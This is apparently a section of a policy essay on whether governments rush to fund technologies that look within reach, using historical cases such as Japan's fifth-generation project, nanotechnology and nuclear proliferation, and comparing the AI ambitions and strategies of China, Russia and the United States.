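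### A race over machines that didn't arrive

Advisers can also tell a government that something is close when it isn't. In October 1981 Japanese officials and researchers invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo and presented a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers. These would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started paying for the work in 1982. Its aims were commercial. Japanese computer makers had spent years following IBM, and the ministry wanted them to lead.

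Other governments reacted quickly. A British committee under John Alvey of British Telecom reported within a year, and the Alvey Programme began in 1983 with about £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. In the United States, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might take over the computer industry. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing program that year. The agency promised Congress a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. DARPA's managers had already wanted to do much of this, but Japan's plan made the money easier to get. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), put the program's total cost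 at about $1 billion over ten years.

None of the three programs produced the intelligent machines that had justified it. Japan spent around ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million. Its researchers built computers with as many as 512 parallel processors and a programming language to run them, but ordinary computers improved and got cheaper so quickly that few people wanted the specialized ones. In 1992 the ministry offered to give the software away. DARPA's vehicle could follow a test road slowly, and the agency abandoned it before the end of the 1980s. The agency's funding advanced parallel computing more than AI. In Britain, official evaluators found that companies and universities had learned to work together, while the country's computer industry kept losing ground.

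This episode supports Gubrud on one point: governments respond to how near a technology looks, and a rival's announcement can make it look nearer. A plan and some confident experts were enough for the British and Americans to start two programs within about two years. The Japanese had allowed ten years for the work, so all three governments began funding the technology well before it was supposed to be five years away.

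But the sums were small. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, roughly 0.002 percent of the American economy in the mid-1980s. The Manhattan Project's share in 1944 was almost two hundred times larger. No government reorganised its industry to get thinking machines first. Governments treated the spending more like insurance, risking only what they could afford to lose, and cut back when the results disappointed them. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office, the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, sharply reduced its support for AI. When a technology that seemed near fails to arrive, later claims that it is near can be harder to believe.

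### Nanotechnology without assemblers

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, a little over two years after Gubrud spoke in Palo Alto. It received about $464 million in its first year, and federal spending under it had passed $40 billion by the mid-2020s. The money went to something other than the technology Gubrud meant, so the initiative supports his prediction only if the prediction is taken to be that governments would spend heavily on anything called nanotechnology.

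The Initiative defined nanotechnology as work with matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which included much existing chemistry, physics and biology. The Initiative funded stronger materials, smaller electronics, drug delivery to tumours, better microscopes and university laboratories. The Pentagon received about a quarter of the first year's money, but for research of the same general kind. In 2002 Petersen and Egan noted that all work at this scale still used variations of conventional manufacturing, and quoted Drexler himself as saying "we're still far from our goal".

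Much of the scientific establishment doubted that the goal was reachable. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who had lobbied for the Initiative, argued in 2001 that no machine could place atoms one at a time as assemblers would need to, because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use fingers of that kind. *A Matter of Size*, a 2006 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might eventually be. It recommended funding experiments to test the idea, but it did not warn that a rival state might have assemblers within five years.

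Within a few years dozens of countries had nanotechnology programs, and officials often justified their own by pointing to the others. The countries were competing for markets and research talent, and no state is known to have started a crash program to build molecular assemblers.

The absence of a race doesn't refute Gubrud, because nobody came close enough to an assembler to meet his condition. The field grew roughly in step with its industry, as he had predicted, although the American government was more patient than he expected. Clinton said that some of the Initiative's goals might take twenty years or more. Governments do fund distant technologies as ordinary science, and several hundred million dollars a year is more than a token sum, but they did not rush the work.

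A case in which a technology never seemed within reach doesn't support the argument that governments fund such technologies once they do. The argument also can't be disproved if people decide that a technology was "within reach" only after seeing a government rush to build it. A fair test requires finding out how soon informed people thought a technology could be built before any government funded it, and must include technologies that were never funded.

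### States that could have built the bomb

The history of nuclear weapons after 1945 is close to that test, because everyone knew that they worked and more countries became able to build them each decade. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them during the 1970s. Nine states have them today. Canada had taken part in the wartime project and had a reactor that could make plutonium by 1947, but it never tried to build a bomb. Sweden worked on a design through the 1950s and gave it up in the 1960s.

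The political scientist Scott Sagan offered three explanations for such differences in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). The familiar one is that a state builds the bomb for security, because a rival has it or might get it, as the Soviet Union did. The second is domestic politics, in which scientists, officers and politicians who would gain from a program persuade the rest of the government that it needs one. Sagan thought this explained India better than the Chinese threat did, because India waited ten years after China's first test in 1964 before testing its own bomb. The third is norms. A state may want the bomb as a mark of a great power, as he argued of France, or give it up to be seen as a responsible member of the international community, as he argued of Ukraine.

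Gubrud's argument draws almost entirely on the first of these. The cases above suggest that he should have drawn more on the second, since DARPA's managers used Japan to win over Congress, and those who believed in a missile gap often wanted more missiles. When a program's advocates also estimate how close a rival is, the threat is hard to separate from the domestic interest.

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way studied 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. They used hazard models to estimate how a country's circumstances affected its chance, in a given year, of first exploring nuclear weapons, seriously pursuing them or acquiring them. Countries with lasting rivalries and frequent military disputes were more likely to take these steps, and those with a great power pledged to defend them were less likely. Growing richer made poor countries more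 likely to seek the bomb, but beyond a certain level of wealth, further growth made countries less likely to seek it.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke studied which countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1939 and 1992 and, separately, which countries had the weapons. They scored each country's ability to build a bomb on seven resources, including uranium deposits, electricity and trained engineers. Both ability and insecurity made a program more likely. Countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one, though governments that did not want a bomb would also have found it easier to sign.

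These results fit Gubrud's view that states are most tempted by a technology within reach when they face a dangerous rival. But they are only moderately strong evidence. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons, so the estimates depend on a handful of cases, and scholars disagree about when some programs began. Mark Bell tested the literature's main variables in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that most neither explained the historical pattern well nor helped to predict new cases.

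Inventing a weapon is also different from copying one. When Canada and Sweden decided against building a nuclear bomb, other countries already had it, and the two could rely on a treaty or on American protection. The United States had no such protector in 1942. Most examples of restraint come from states that had something else to rely on, which a great power facing its main rival may lack.

Great powers have still given up weapons they found attractive. In the early 1960s American engineers successfully ran two reactors for Project Pluto, an unmanned nuclear-powered missile that could have flown very long distances at low altitude. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1964. Ballistic missiles could do the same job, and some officials worried that the project would provoke the Soviet Union into building a similar missile. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States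 had already developed and produced. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own program, but the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Neither example involves a technology that its builders expected to bring a decisive advantage, so both are weak evidence of what a government would do with such a technology.

### The programs that nobody funded

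Any list of famous state programs exaggerates how often governments fund technologies that seem within reach. Suppose that over the last century experts had described fifty technologies as within five years' reach, and governments had started crash programs for ten of them. Those ten would have left laboratories and memoirs, while most of the other forty would have left only a few rejected proposals in an archive. Someone who studied only the well-known programs would conclude that governments had funded every such technology, when they had funded one in five.

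Hindsight makes governments seem more likely to fund feasible technologies than they were. Historians tend to assume that an idea was never feasible if a government turned it down and nobody built it, while an idea that a government funded successfully looks as if it had been within reach all along. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because some funded programs stay hidden for decades, as the Soviet biological weapons program did.

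The nuclear statistics partly avoid the problem because they include the countries that did nothing. Nobody has a comparable list for technologies. Making one would mean using old forecasts and funding proposals to find what experts and officials were predicting at the time, then checking whether governments funded each technology. Without such a list, we can show from history that governments sometimes behave as Gubrud expected, but not how often.

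### How much does the bomb have in common with AI?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are very common in American policy, including a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections to the comparison are that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

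The nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons is more critical, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray and that the US government needs time and room to deal with the dangers. She partly accepts one comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a powerful model, so in both cases one person bears great responsibility. But the harm from a model comes later, when many other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a product to the public.

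That point is about who controls a technology once it exists, and the funding argument doesn't depend on it. Gubrud's argument depends on governments fearing that a rival will get AI first, and they could fear that about a general-purpose technology as easily as about a weapon. Gibbons's objection to treating AI as a new Manhattan Project is more relevant. Using that label means assuming that a rival is close behind and that the goal is worth any expense, which are the beliefs that make a government spend. In 1942 the belief about the rival was wrong. A president who hears this label applied to AI may conclude that the race is already established and skip the intelligence work that ought to come first.

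The historian Adam Tooze objects on different grounds, arguing in *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) that private finance separates AI from the bomb. He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Roosevelt could have stopped the work in 1943 by cutting its funding. An American president who wanted to slow AI today would have to consider the effect on pension funds, share prices and a good part of the country's economic growth. A government might therefore keep supporting the technology even if it had no rival to fear. Gubrud didn't consider that a government might come to depend on industry in this way.

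## What have China, Russia and the United States said they want from AI?

Since 2017, the governments of China, Russia and the United States have all said they want to lead the world in AI, mostly for economic growth and military strength. Their strategies mention AGI only occasionally, usually as a subject for research, although in 2026 President Trump promised that the United States would lead in "super intelligence". A government can announce a goal without spending much on it, so an announcement is weaker evidence of a race than a budget. But governments react to each other's announcements, as the British and Americans did to Japan's computer plan in 1981, and even claims meant for a domestic audience can alarm a rival.

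### China's plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the English text, with an introduction that describes the plan as "aspirational". The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage. It also admitted that China was behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it set targets for the next thirteen years:

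| Year | Standing China wanted | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

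These sums are targets for the size of an industry, not government budgets. Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) put the 2025 figure for the core industry at $59 billion. The State Council expected companies to choose the technologies, while the government handled planning, regulation and security. Most of the uses it listed were civilian, such as farm machinery, court records and care for old people, but it also wanted civilian researchers to work with the armed forces so that AI could support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. The plan's aims were leadership, economic growth and military strength.

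China's industry ministry estimated that the country's core AI industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times that year's target and already more than the target for 2030. The estimate depends on which companies officials count. A large industry also doesn't necessarily put China in the lead, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones.

By 2025 the State Council was more interested in getting people to use AI. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), or "AI Plus" policy, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, rising to over 90 percent by 2030, and it promises an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The State Council didn't define the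 rate, so if a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 70 percent without much change in how anyone works. The aims are almost entirely economic and social. The policy mentions national security, but none of its six fields is military, and it describes AI as "an international public good".

China's current five-year plan, which its legislature adopted in March 2026, returns to the theme of competition. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government wants to gain the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". It promises to extend AI Plus, study whether to build very large computing clusters, and raise the country's research spending by more than 7 percent a year. The economist Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.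 According to the defence publisher Janes, the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which includes the use of AI and autonomous systems.

Among the technologies to encourage, the plan also lists "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in the EUCLERA translation, a phrase that caused some excitement abroad. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, translated the same idea in the draft plan as "artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

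The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system with many uses that need not match a human mind. The writer Johanna Costigan prefers this reading in the DigiChina forum, and points out that the government's work report for 2026 left the term out, which suggests a goal for later. Participants in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, disagreed about how much the phrase matters. One objected that it had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and another replied that a five-year plan matters more because officials' promotions usually depend on it. That is a good reason to take the phrase seriously, but under either translation it is one clause with no date or budget.

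### What Putin told the schoolchildren

Vladimir Putin made the best-known declaration on September 1, 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, during a televised lesson in Yaroslavl about choosing a career. The Kremlin expected more than a million pupils to watch. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), mention space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science as promising fields, but not AI. He discussed AI later, while talking with students, and told them, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

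News reports seldom quote the rest of Putin's remarks. According to GantNews, he said that if Russia took the lead it would share its technology with the world, as it was already doing with nuclear technology. The Associated Press (2017) reported his view that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. These statements make his remark about AI sound more like a warning than a plan of conquest. The offer to share wasn't quite a promise of generosity, since Russia shares nuclear technology largely by selling reactors. Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars, so he was thinking about military power as well as trade.

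Putin's sentence about AI leadership was soon taken out of context abroad. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some "more excitable outlets" claimed Putin had said Russia would use AI to take over the world. Elon Musk responded within days that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The political scientist Michael Horowitz began *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) by crediting Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

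Russia had no national AI strategy when Putin spoke. He approved one, running to 2030, by decree on October 10, 2019. The decree, the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), required yearly progress reports and funding in each federal budget. The strategy's aims were higher living standards, national security and a competitive economy, including a leading position in AI. It hardly mentioned weapons. It described "strong" AI, which could think and adapt as people do, as a difficult problem for basic research. Although few people abroad noticed, Russia had therefore put something like AGI into a national strategy more than six years before China's five-year plan did.

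Putin revised the strategy in February 2024 and added numerical targets. Russian organisations were to spend 850 billion roubles a year on AI by 2030, up from 123 billion in 2022. The country's supercomputers were to reach a combined speed of at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second), about fourteen times their speed in 2022.

Since then Putin has talked more about independence. According to the Moscow university HSE, he told the Valdai Club, a foreign-policy forum, that most platforms using AI were foreign and that Russia needed "sovereign" AI. Officials then rushed out a patriotic school lesson on the subject, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024). In July 2026 Putin signed a law that defines "sovereign" and "national" AI models for the first time, according to Sputnik Arabic's *بوتين يوقع قانونا يؤسس لتطوير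 نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي السيادية في روسيا* (2026).

He hasn't given up the word "leadership". On November 26, 2026, he told a Moscow conference that Russia needed an updated strategy, running to 2036, if it wanted a leading position in developing AI. Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a Xinhua dispatch, lists four things he asked for:

- more reliable Russian data, in digital form, for training domestic models
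- a page on every mobile operating system used in Russia where people can choose an AI model, with Russian ones among the options
- conditions that speed up the adoption of Russian models and so attract investment in them
- more use of AI in scientific research

Requiring phones to offer a Russian AI model is a sensible way to protect the home market, but it is a modest aim compared with Vladimir Putin's earlier remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

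### How far behind Russia is

Russia was aiming for its national supercomputers to reach one exaflop in 2030, far less computing power than one American company had installed by 2024. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about a million billion calculations per second at the low precision that AI developers use, so one exaflop at that precision would take about 1,000 chips. If the Russian government meant the higher precision of scientific computing, at which each chip is much slower, the target would take about 15,000. Musk's company xAI put 100,000 H100s into a single data centre in Memphis in 2024, more than six times the higher figure.

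In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power, China about 15 percent, and all other countries together about 10 percent. The estimate covers only the machines the researchers could find. Secret ones would change it somewhat, but Russia would need an enormous amount of hidden hardware to come close to China.

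Russia is just as short of money. The target of 850 billion roubles was worth about $9 billion when Putin set it. Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 alone, according to Stanford University's AI Index, and that figure leaves out what the largest companies spent on their own data centres. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

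Russia has capable companies. Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* describes a 2025 exhibition where Putin saw assistants based on GigaChat, a language model from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and Alice AI, a model from the internet company Yandex. He argued there that Russia's growing nuclear industry could power more computing. But Russia is shorter of advanced chips and specialists than of electricity. Western sanctions have cut off legal supplies of the best chips since 2022, and the digital ministry estimated that about 100,000 computing specialists left the country that year. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, one of its main 2025 models, starting from Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to use. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in 2024, behind India and Brazil.

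This is why most accounts now describe two competitors, the United States and China. Russia still matters in the arms race over military AI, because it can put modest software into large numbers of drones and test them in Ukraine. But it is unlikely to reach AGI first without far more compute than its government has planned for.

### From "leadership" to "dominance" in Washington

The United States had the strongest AI companies throughout this period, so its leaders have talked about keeping a lead. In February 2019, Trump signed an executive order called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order cited economic strength, national security and American influence over how AI develops. It told agencies to prioritize AI research but provided no new money, and it referred to "strategic competitors" without naming them. The next day, the Pentagon published a summary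 of its AI strategy, which said China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Its members rejected the comparison with the race to the moon, because AI is not a single breakthrough that one country reaches first.

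The Trump administration embraced that comparison four years later. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July, with "Winning the Race" above the title and an opening statement in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the administration argues that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, observes that the plan treats AI dominance as the foundation of national security.

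A race to build the largest AI ecosystem has no finishing line, unlike the race to the moon, and a country can enlarge its ecosystem by selling and using AI as much as by inventing it. The White House (2025) announced a plan of over 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Many of them remove regulations or speed up construction, and exporting American AI is a leading item. The plan sets no date for winning and doesn't make AGI its goal.

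In Ireland on September 13, 2026, Trump dismissed calls to slow down on AI, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that the United States would lead in "super intelligence" and that "globalists" would never control it, according to Clark's *Trump* (2026), an article for the conservative site RedState. A few days later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he ruled out working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

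By November the White House website's menu listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's priorities, above the economy and national security. The menu appears on *ICYMI* (2026), a White House page about a Trump interview. SI evidently stands for super intelligence. If Trump meant superintelligence in the strict sense, this would be the most ambitious goal any of the three governments has declared. But the heading links to the website's general section on technology and innovation, so he may just be using a grander name for AI.

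### Quoting the other side

Officials in each country have used the others' declarations to justify their own. In 2017 China's State Council argued that the major developed countries had already made AI a national strategy and were trying to "seize the initiative". The claim had some basis, since President Obama's White House had published a strategy for AI research in October 2016.

That November Schmidt told a Washington audience that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, and stressed that the Chinese government had said so. The State Council's plan was more cautious. It promised a world-leading level in only some technologies and uses by 2025, and aimed to make China the main centre of innovation by 2030, which is different from dominating an industry. Still, Schmidt's reading wasn't outlandish. 中国经贸聚焦's *China’s Artificial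 Intelligence Revolution* (2017), published in the English edition of a Chinese magazine, also said that the plan could take China past the United States. Schmidt's commission later made the possibility of being overtaken its main argument for spending more.

Three days after the American action plan came out in July 2025, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting a few countries keep the technology for themselves. China's five-year plan included the proposal alongside language about fierce competition. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* advised American and European officials to treat the five-year plan as a warning and a call to action, even though it found the plan more concerned with spreading AI through the economy than with inventing the most advanced systems. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies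 push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" and quoted a researcher who contrasted its confidence with the worry five years earlier about falling behind. Rebecca Arcesati's *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, however, warned that going all in on AI would not guarantee success.

On December 4, 2026, Trump called the microchip the world's most powerful weapon and said that whoever first gained superiority in AI would win the technological race, according to the Russian site Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Putin had told the pupils in Yaroslavl something very similar, but Trump was comparing the United States only with China.

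Jervis's security dilemma also applies to declarations like these. The State Council wrote its plans largely to direct Chinese ministries and provinces, and Putin was giving careers advice, but foreign officials had to consider what would happen if they meant what they said. Their fear had some basis, since China and the United States both named military strength as an aim. The declarations don't fit the timing in Gubrud's account, because China and Russia announced their ambitions in 2017, when few experts thought AGI was five years away. Both countries had reason enough to want the lead, since they expected AI to be profitable and militarily useful long before AGI arrived.

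The table sets each declaration against the position in late 2026.

| Declaration | Declared aim | Target date | Money named | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 plan | Leadership, growth, military strength | 2030 | Core industry of over 1 trillion yuan | Industry target passed in 2025 by official count; best models some months behind American ones |
| China, AI Plus, 2025 | Use of AI throughout the economy and society | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | No overall sum | First deadline still a year away |
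| China, five-year plan, 2026 | Growth, self-reliance, military strength; AGI as something to explore | 2030 | National research spending up over 7 percent a year | First year of the plan |
| Russia, 2019 strategy, revised 2024 | Living standards, security, a leading position; "strong" AI as basic research | 2030 | 850 billion roubles a year from Russian organisations | Far behind both rivals; Putin wants a new version to 2036 |
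| United States, 2019 order | Leadership for the economy and security | None | None | American companies build the most capable models |
| United States, 2021 commission | Staying ahead of China, especially in defence | 2025 for the armed forces | $32 billion a year for non-military research by 2026 | Congress never approved research budgets near that size |
| United States, 2025 action plan | Dominance, for economic and military benefits | None | No overall sum | Lead over China of some months |
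| United States, Trump's statements of 2026 | Beating China; leading in "super intelligence" | None | None | No agreed test of success |

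## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

Analysts disagree about whether the United States and China want the same thing from AI. Some think that both governments want the most capable systems, and that each knows the other does. Others think that American companies are pursuing AGI while China mainly wants cheap, widely used AI. Still others think that the race is largely a story that suits the people who tell it, but that it could come true because governments believe it.

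American policy depends a good deal on whether the two countries are racing for the same thing. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he often hears about AI safety: America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Many people who defend American strategy to him first admit that they aren't experts on China. He put the question to a dozen people who are, and they disagreed with one another.

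### Laboratories that want AGI

Several specialists long insisted that neither China's government nor its companies were putting serious money into AGI, but they have become less certain. In a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears devoted to building AGI. Moonshot says its goals are AGI and globalization. Alibaba had publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence by October 2025. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) presents this as a challenge to the common belief that China cares only about practical uses.

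Some Chinese developers also want AI that improves itself, a likely route to superintelligence. In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she was speaking at a state-backed technology forum, to a room packed with policymakers and investors. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November the Chinese laboratory Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Chinese officials almost certainly know what their companies are attempting.

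The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that he is an outlier because he thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers, who expect to borrow the Americans' work on alignment and security instead of doing it themselves. By his account, they want the same thing as the Americans but would rather not be the first to pay for it. This resembles Gubrud's prediction that countries unable to afford a crash program would get there soon after the leader, at a lower cost.

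Founders in China, like those in America, have good reason to promise AGI to investors, so their statements are weak evidence about what the Chinese government wants. The term may also mean different things in the two countries. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. She suspects that these visions differ because China already has factories and America already has chips. If so, each country might fail to recognise what the other is building.

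### Cheap models and humanoid robots

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, makes the best-known case that China has a different goal from the United States. He told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that speeds up manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and that they are not aiming for AGI. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), and an earlier Brookings article, *China is running multiple AI races*, describe Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

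Chinese developers improve efficiency by relying heavily on mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text and so needs less computing. They also store a model's numbers less precisely. Storing a number in 4 bits instead of 16 takes a quarter of the memory but lowers quality somewhat. Many Chinese companies try to win users by letting anyone download their models, and developers now download them more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In robotics, the Chinese firm Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for them.

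Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that AI is by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most. But he thinks they see it as something that helps many industries, whereas Americans treat each new result as a sign of how close AGI is. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng argues in *China's AI Strategy* that his country's approach is shrewder. He compares the American boom to the dot-com bubble and expects free Chinese models to win over the developing world first, much as Mao's armies surrounded the cities from the countryside. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) likens the American effort to a series of sprints and the Chinese effort to a marathon.

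Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, so his claim concerns policymakers and the industry as a whole. He attributes China's choices partly to a shortage of chips and capital and partly to the government's priorities. Both causes produce the same behaviour for now, but they lead to different predictions. If Chinese companies build small, efficient models because they can't get enough chips, they will probably build much bigger ones when they can. If they do it because Beijing prefers AI in factories, extra chips will go to the factories.

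### Evidence that could settle it

Four kinds of evidence could help show what Beijing wants.

| Evidence | Expected if Beijing wants AGI first | Expected if Beijing mainly wants wide use | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Huge sums for a few laboratories | Money spread across many industries | Priority for chips, robots and adoption |
| Compute | Most of it training new models | Most of it serving users | About 15 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power; how companies divide it is mostly secret |
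| Laboratory heads | Talk of AGI in private too | Talk of customers and costs | Several talk of AGI, one of them in a leaked private meeting |
| Party and state documents | Targets and dates for AGI | Targets and dates for adoption | Dated targets for adoption; one clause on AGI, with no date |

The documents and the known public funding support Chan's view, while the laboratory heads support Chorzempa's. Much of this conflict would be resolved if the companies and the government want different things. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI under a government that has so far put more effort into getting people to use AI.

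Private budgets are harder to interpret. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and in April 2026 Chan put the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for the year at $650 billion. A country racing for AGI as fast as it can would want to spend more than Chinese companies do, but those companies may not have the money. The share of its computing that each company devotes to training its next model would be more informative.

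The closest thing to a Chinese crash program is the effort to build a domestic semiconductor industry, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. American restrictions, first on Huawei and then, in 2022 and 2023, on sales of advanced chips and the tools to make them, persuaded Chinese leaders that they needed their own supply. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of it. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase production from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two, although they lose many chips to defects because they lack the best Dutch lithography machines. This effort is strong evidence that China wants to stop depending on the United States, but not that it is trying to build AGI, because the same chips could train a superintelligence or run large numbers of customer-service assistants.

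Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones despite the shortage. Chan attributes this to efficiency, real innovation, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation suits a country that wants to keep up cheaply more than one that wants to be first, because the leader has no better model to copy.

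### Who gains from talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge were early critics of talk of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of race rhetoric, which can do harm even if nobody is seriously racing. They worried that either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would favour cooperation. They acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's ambition to lead. *Killer Apps* (2019), from CNAS, a Washington defence research organisation, also called the "AI arms race" a mistaken picture that created new risks.

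Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the idea of a race between the United States and China towards a decisive advantage misdescribes what China is doing, but could become true if Americans act on it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, traces the idea through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for instance, argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that AI's greatest risk was China winning "global dominance".

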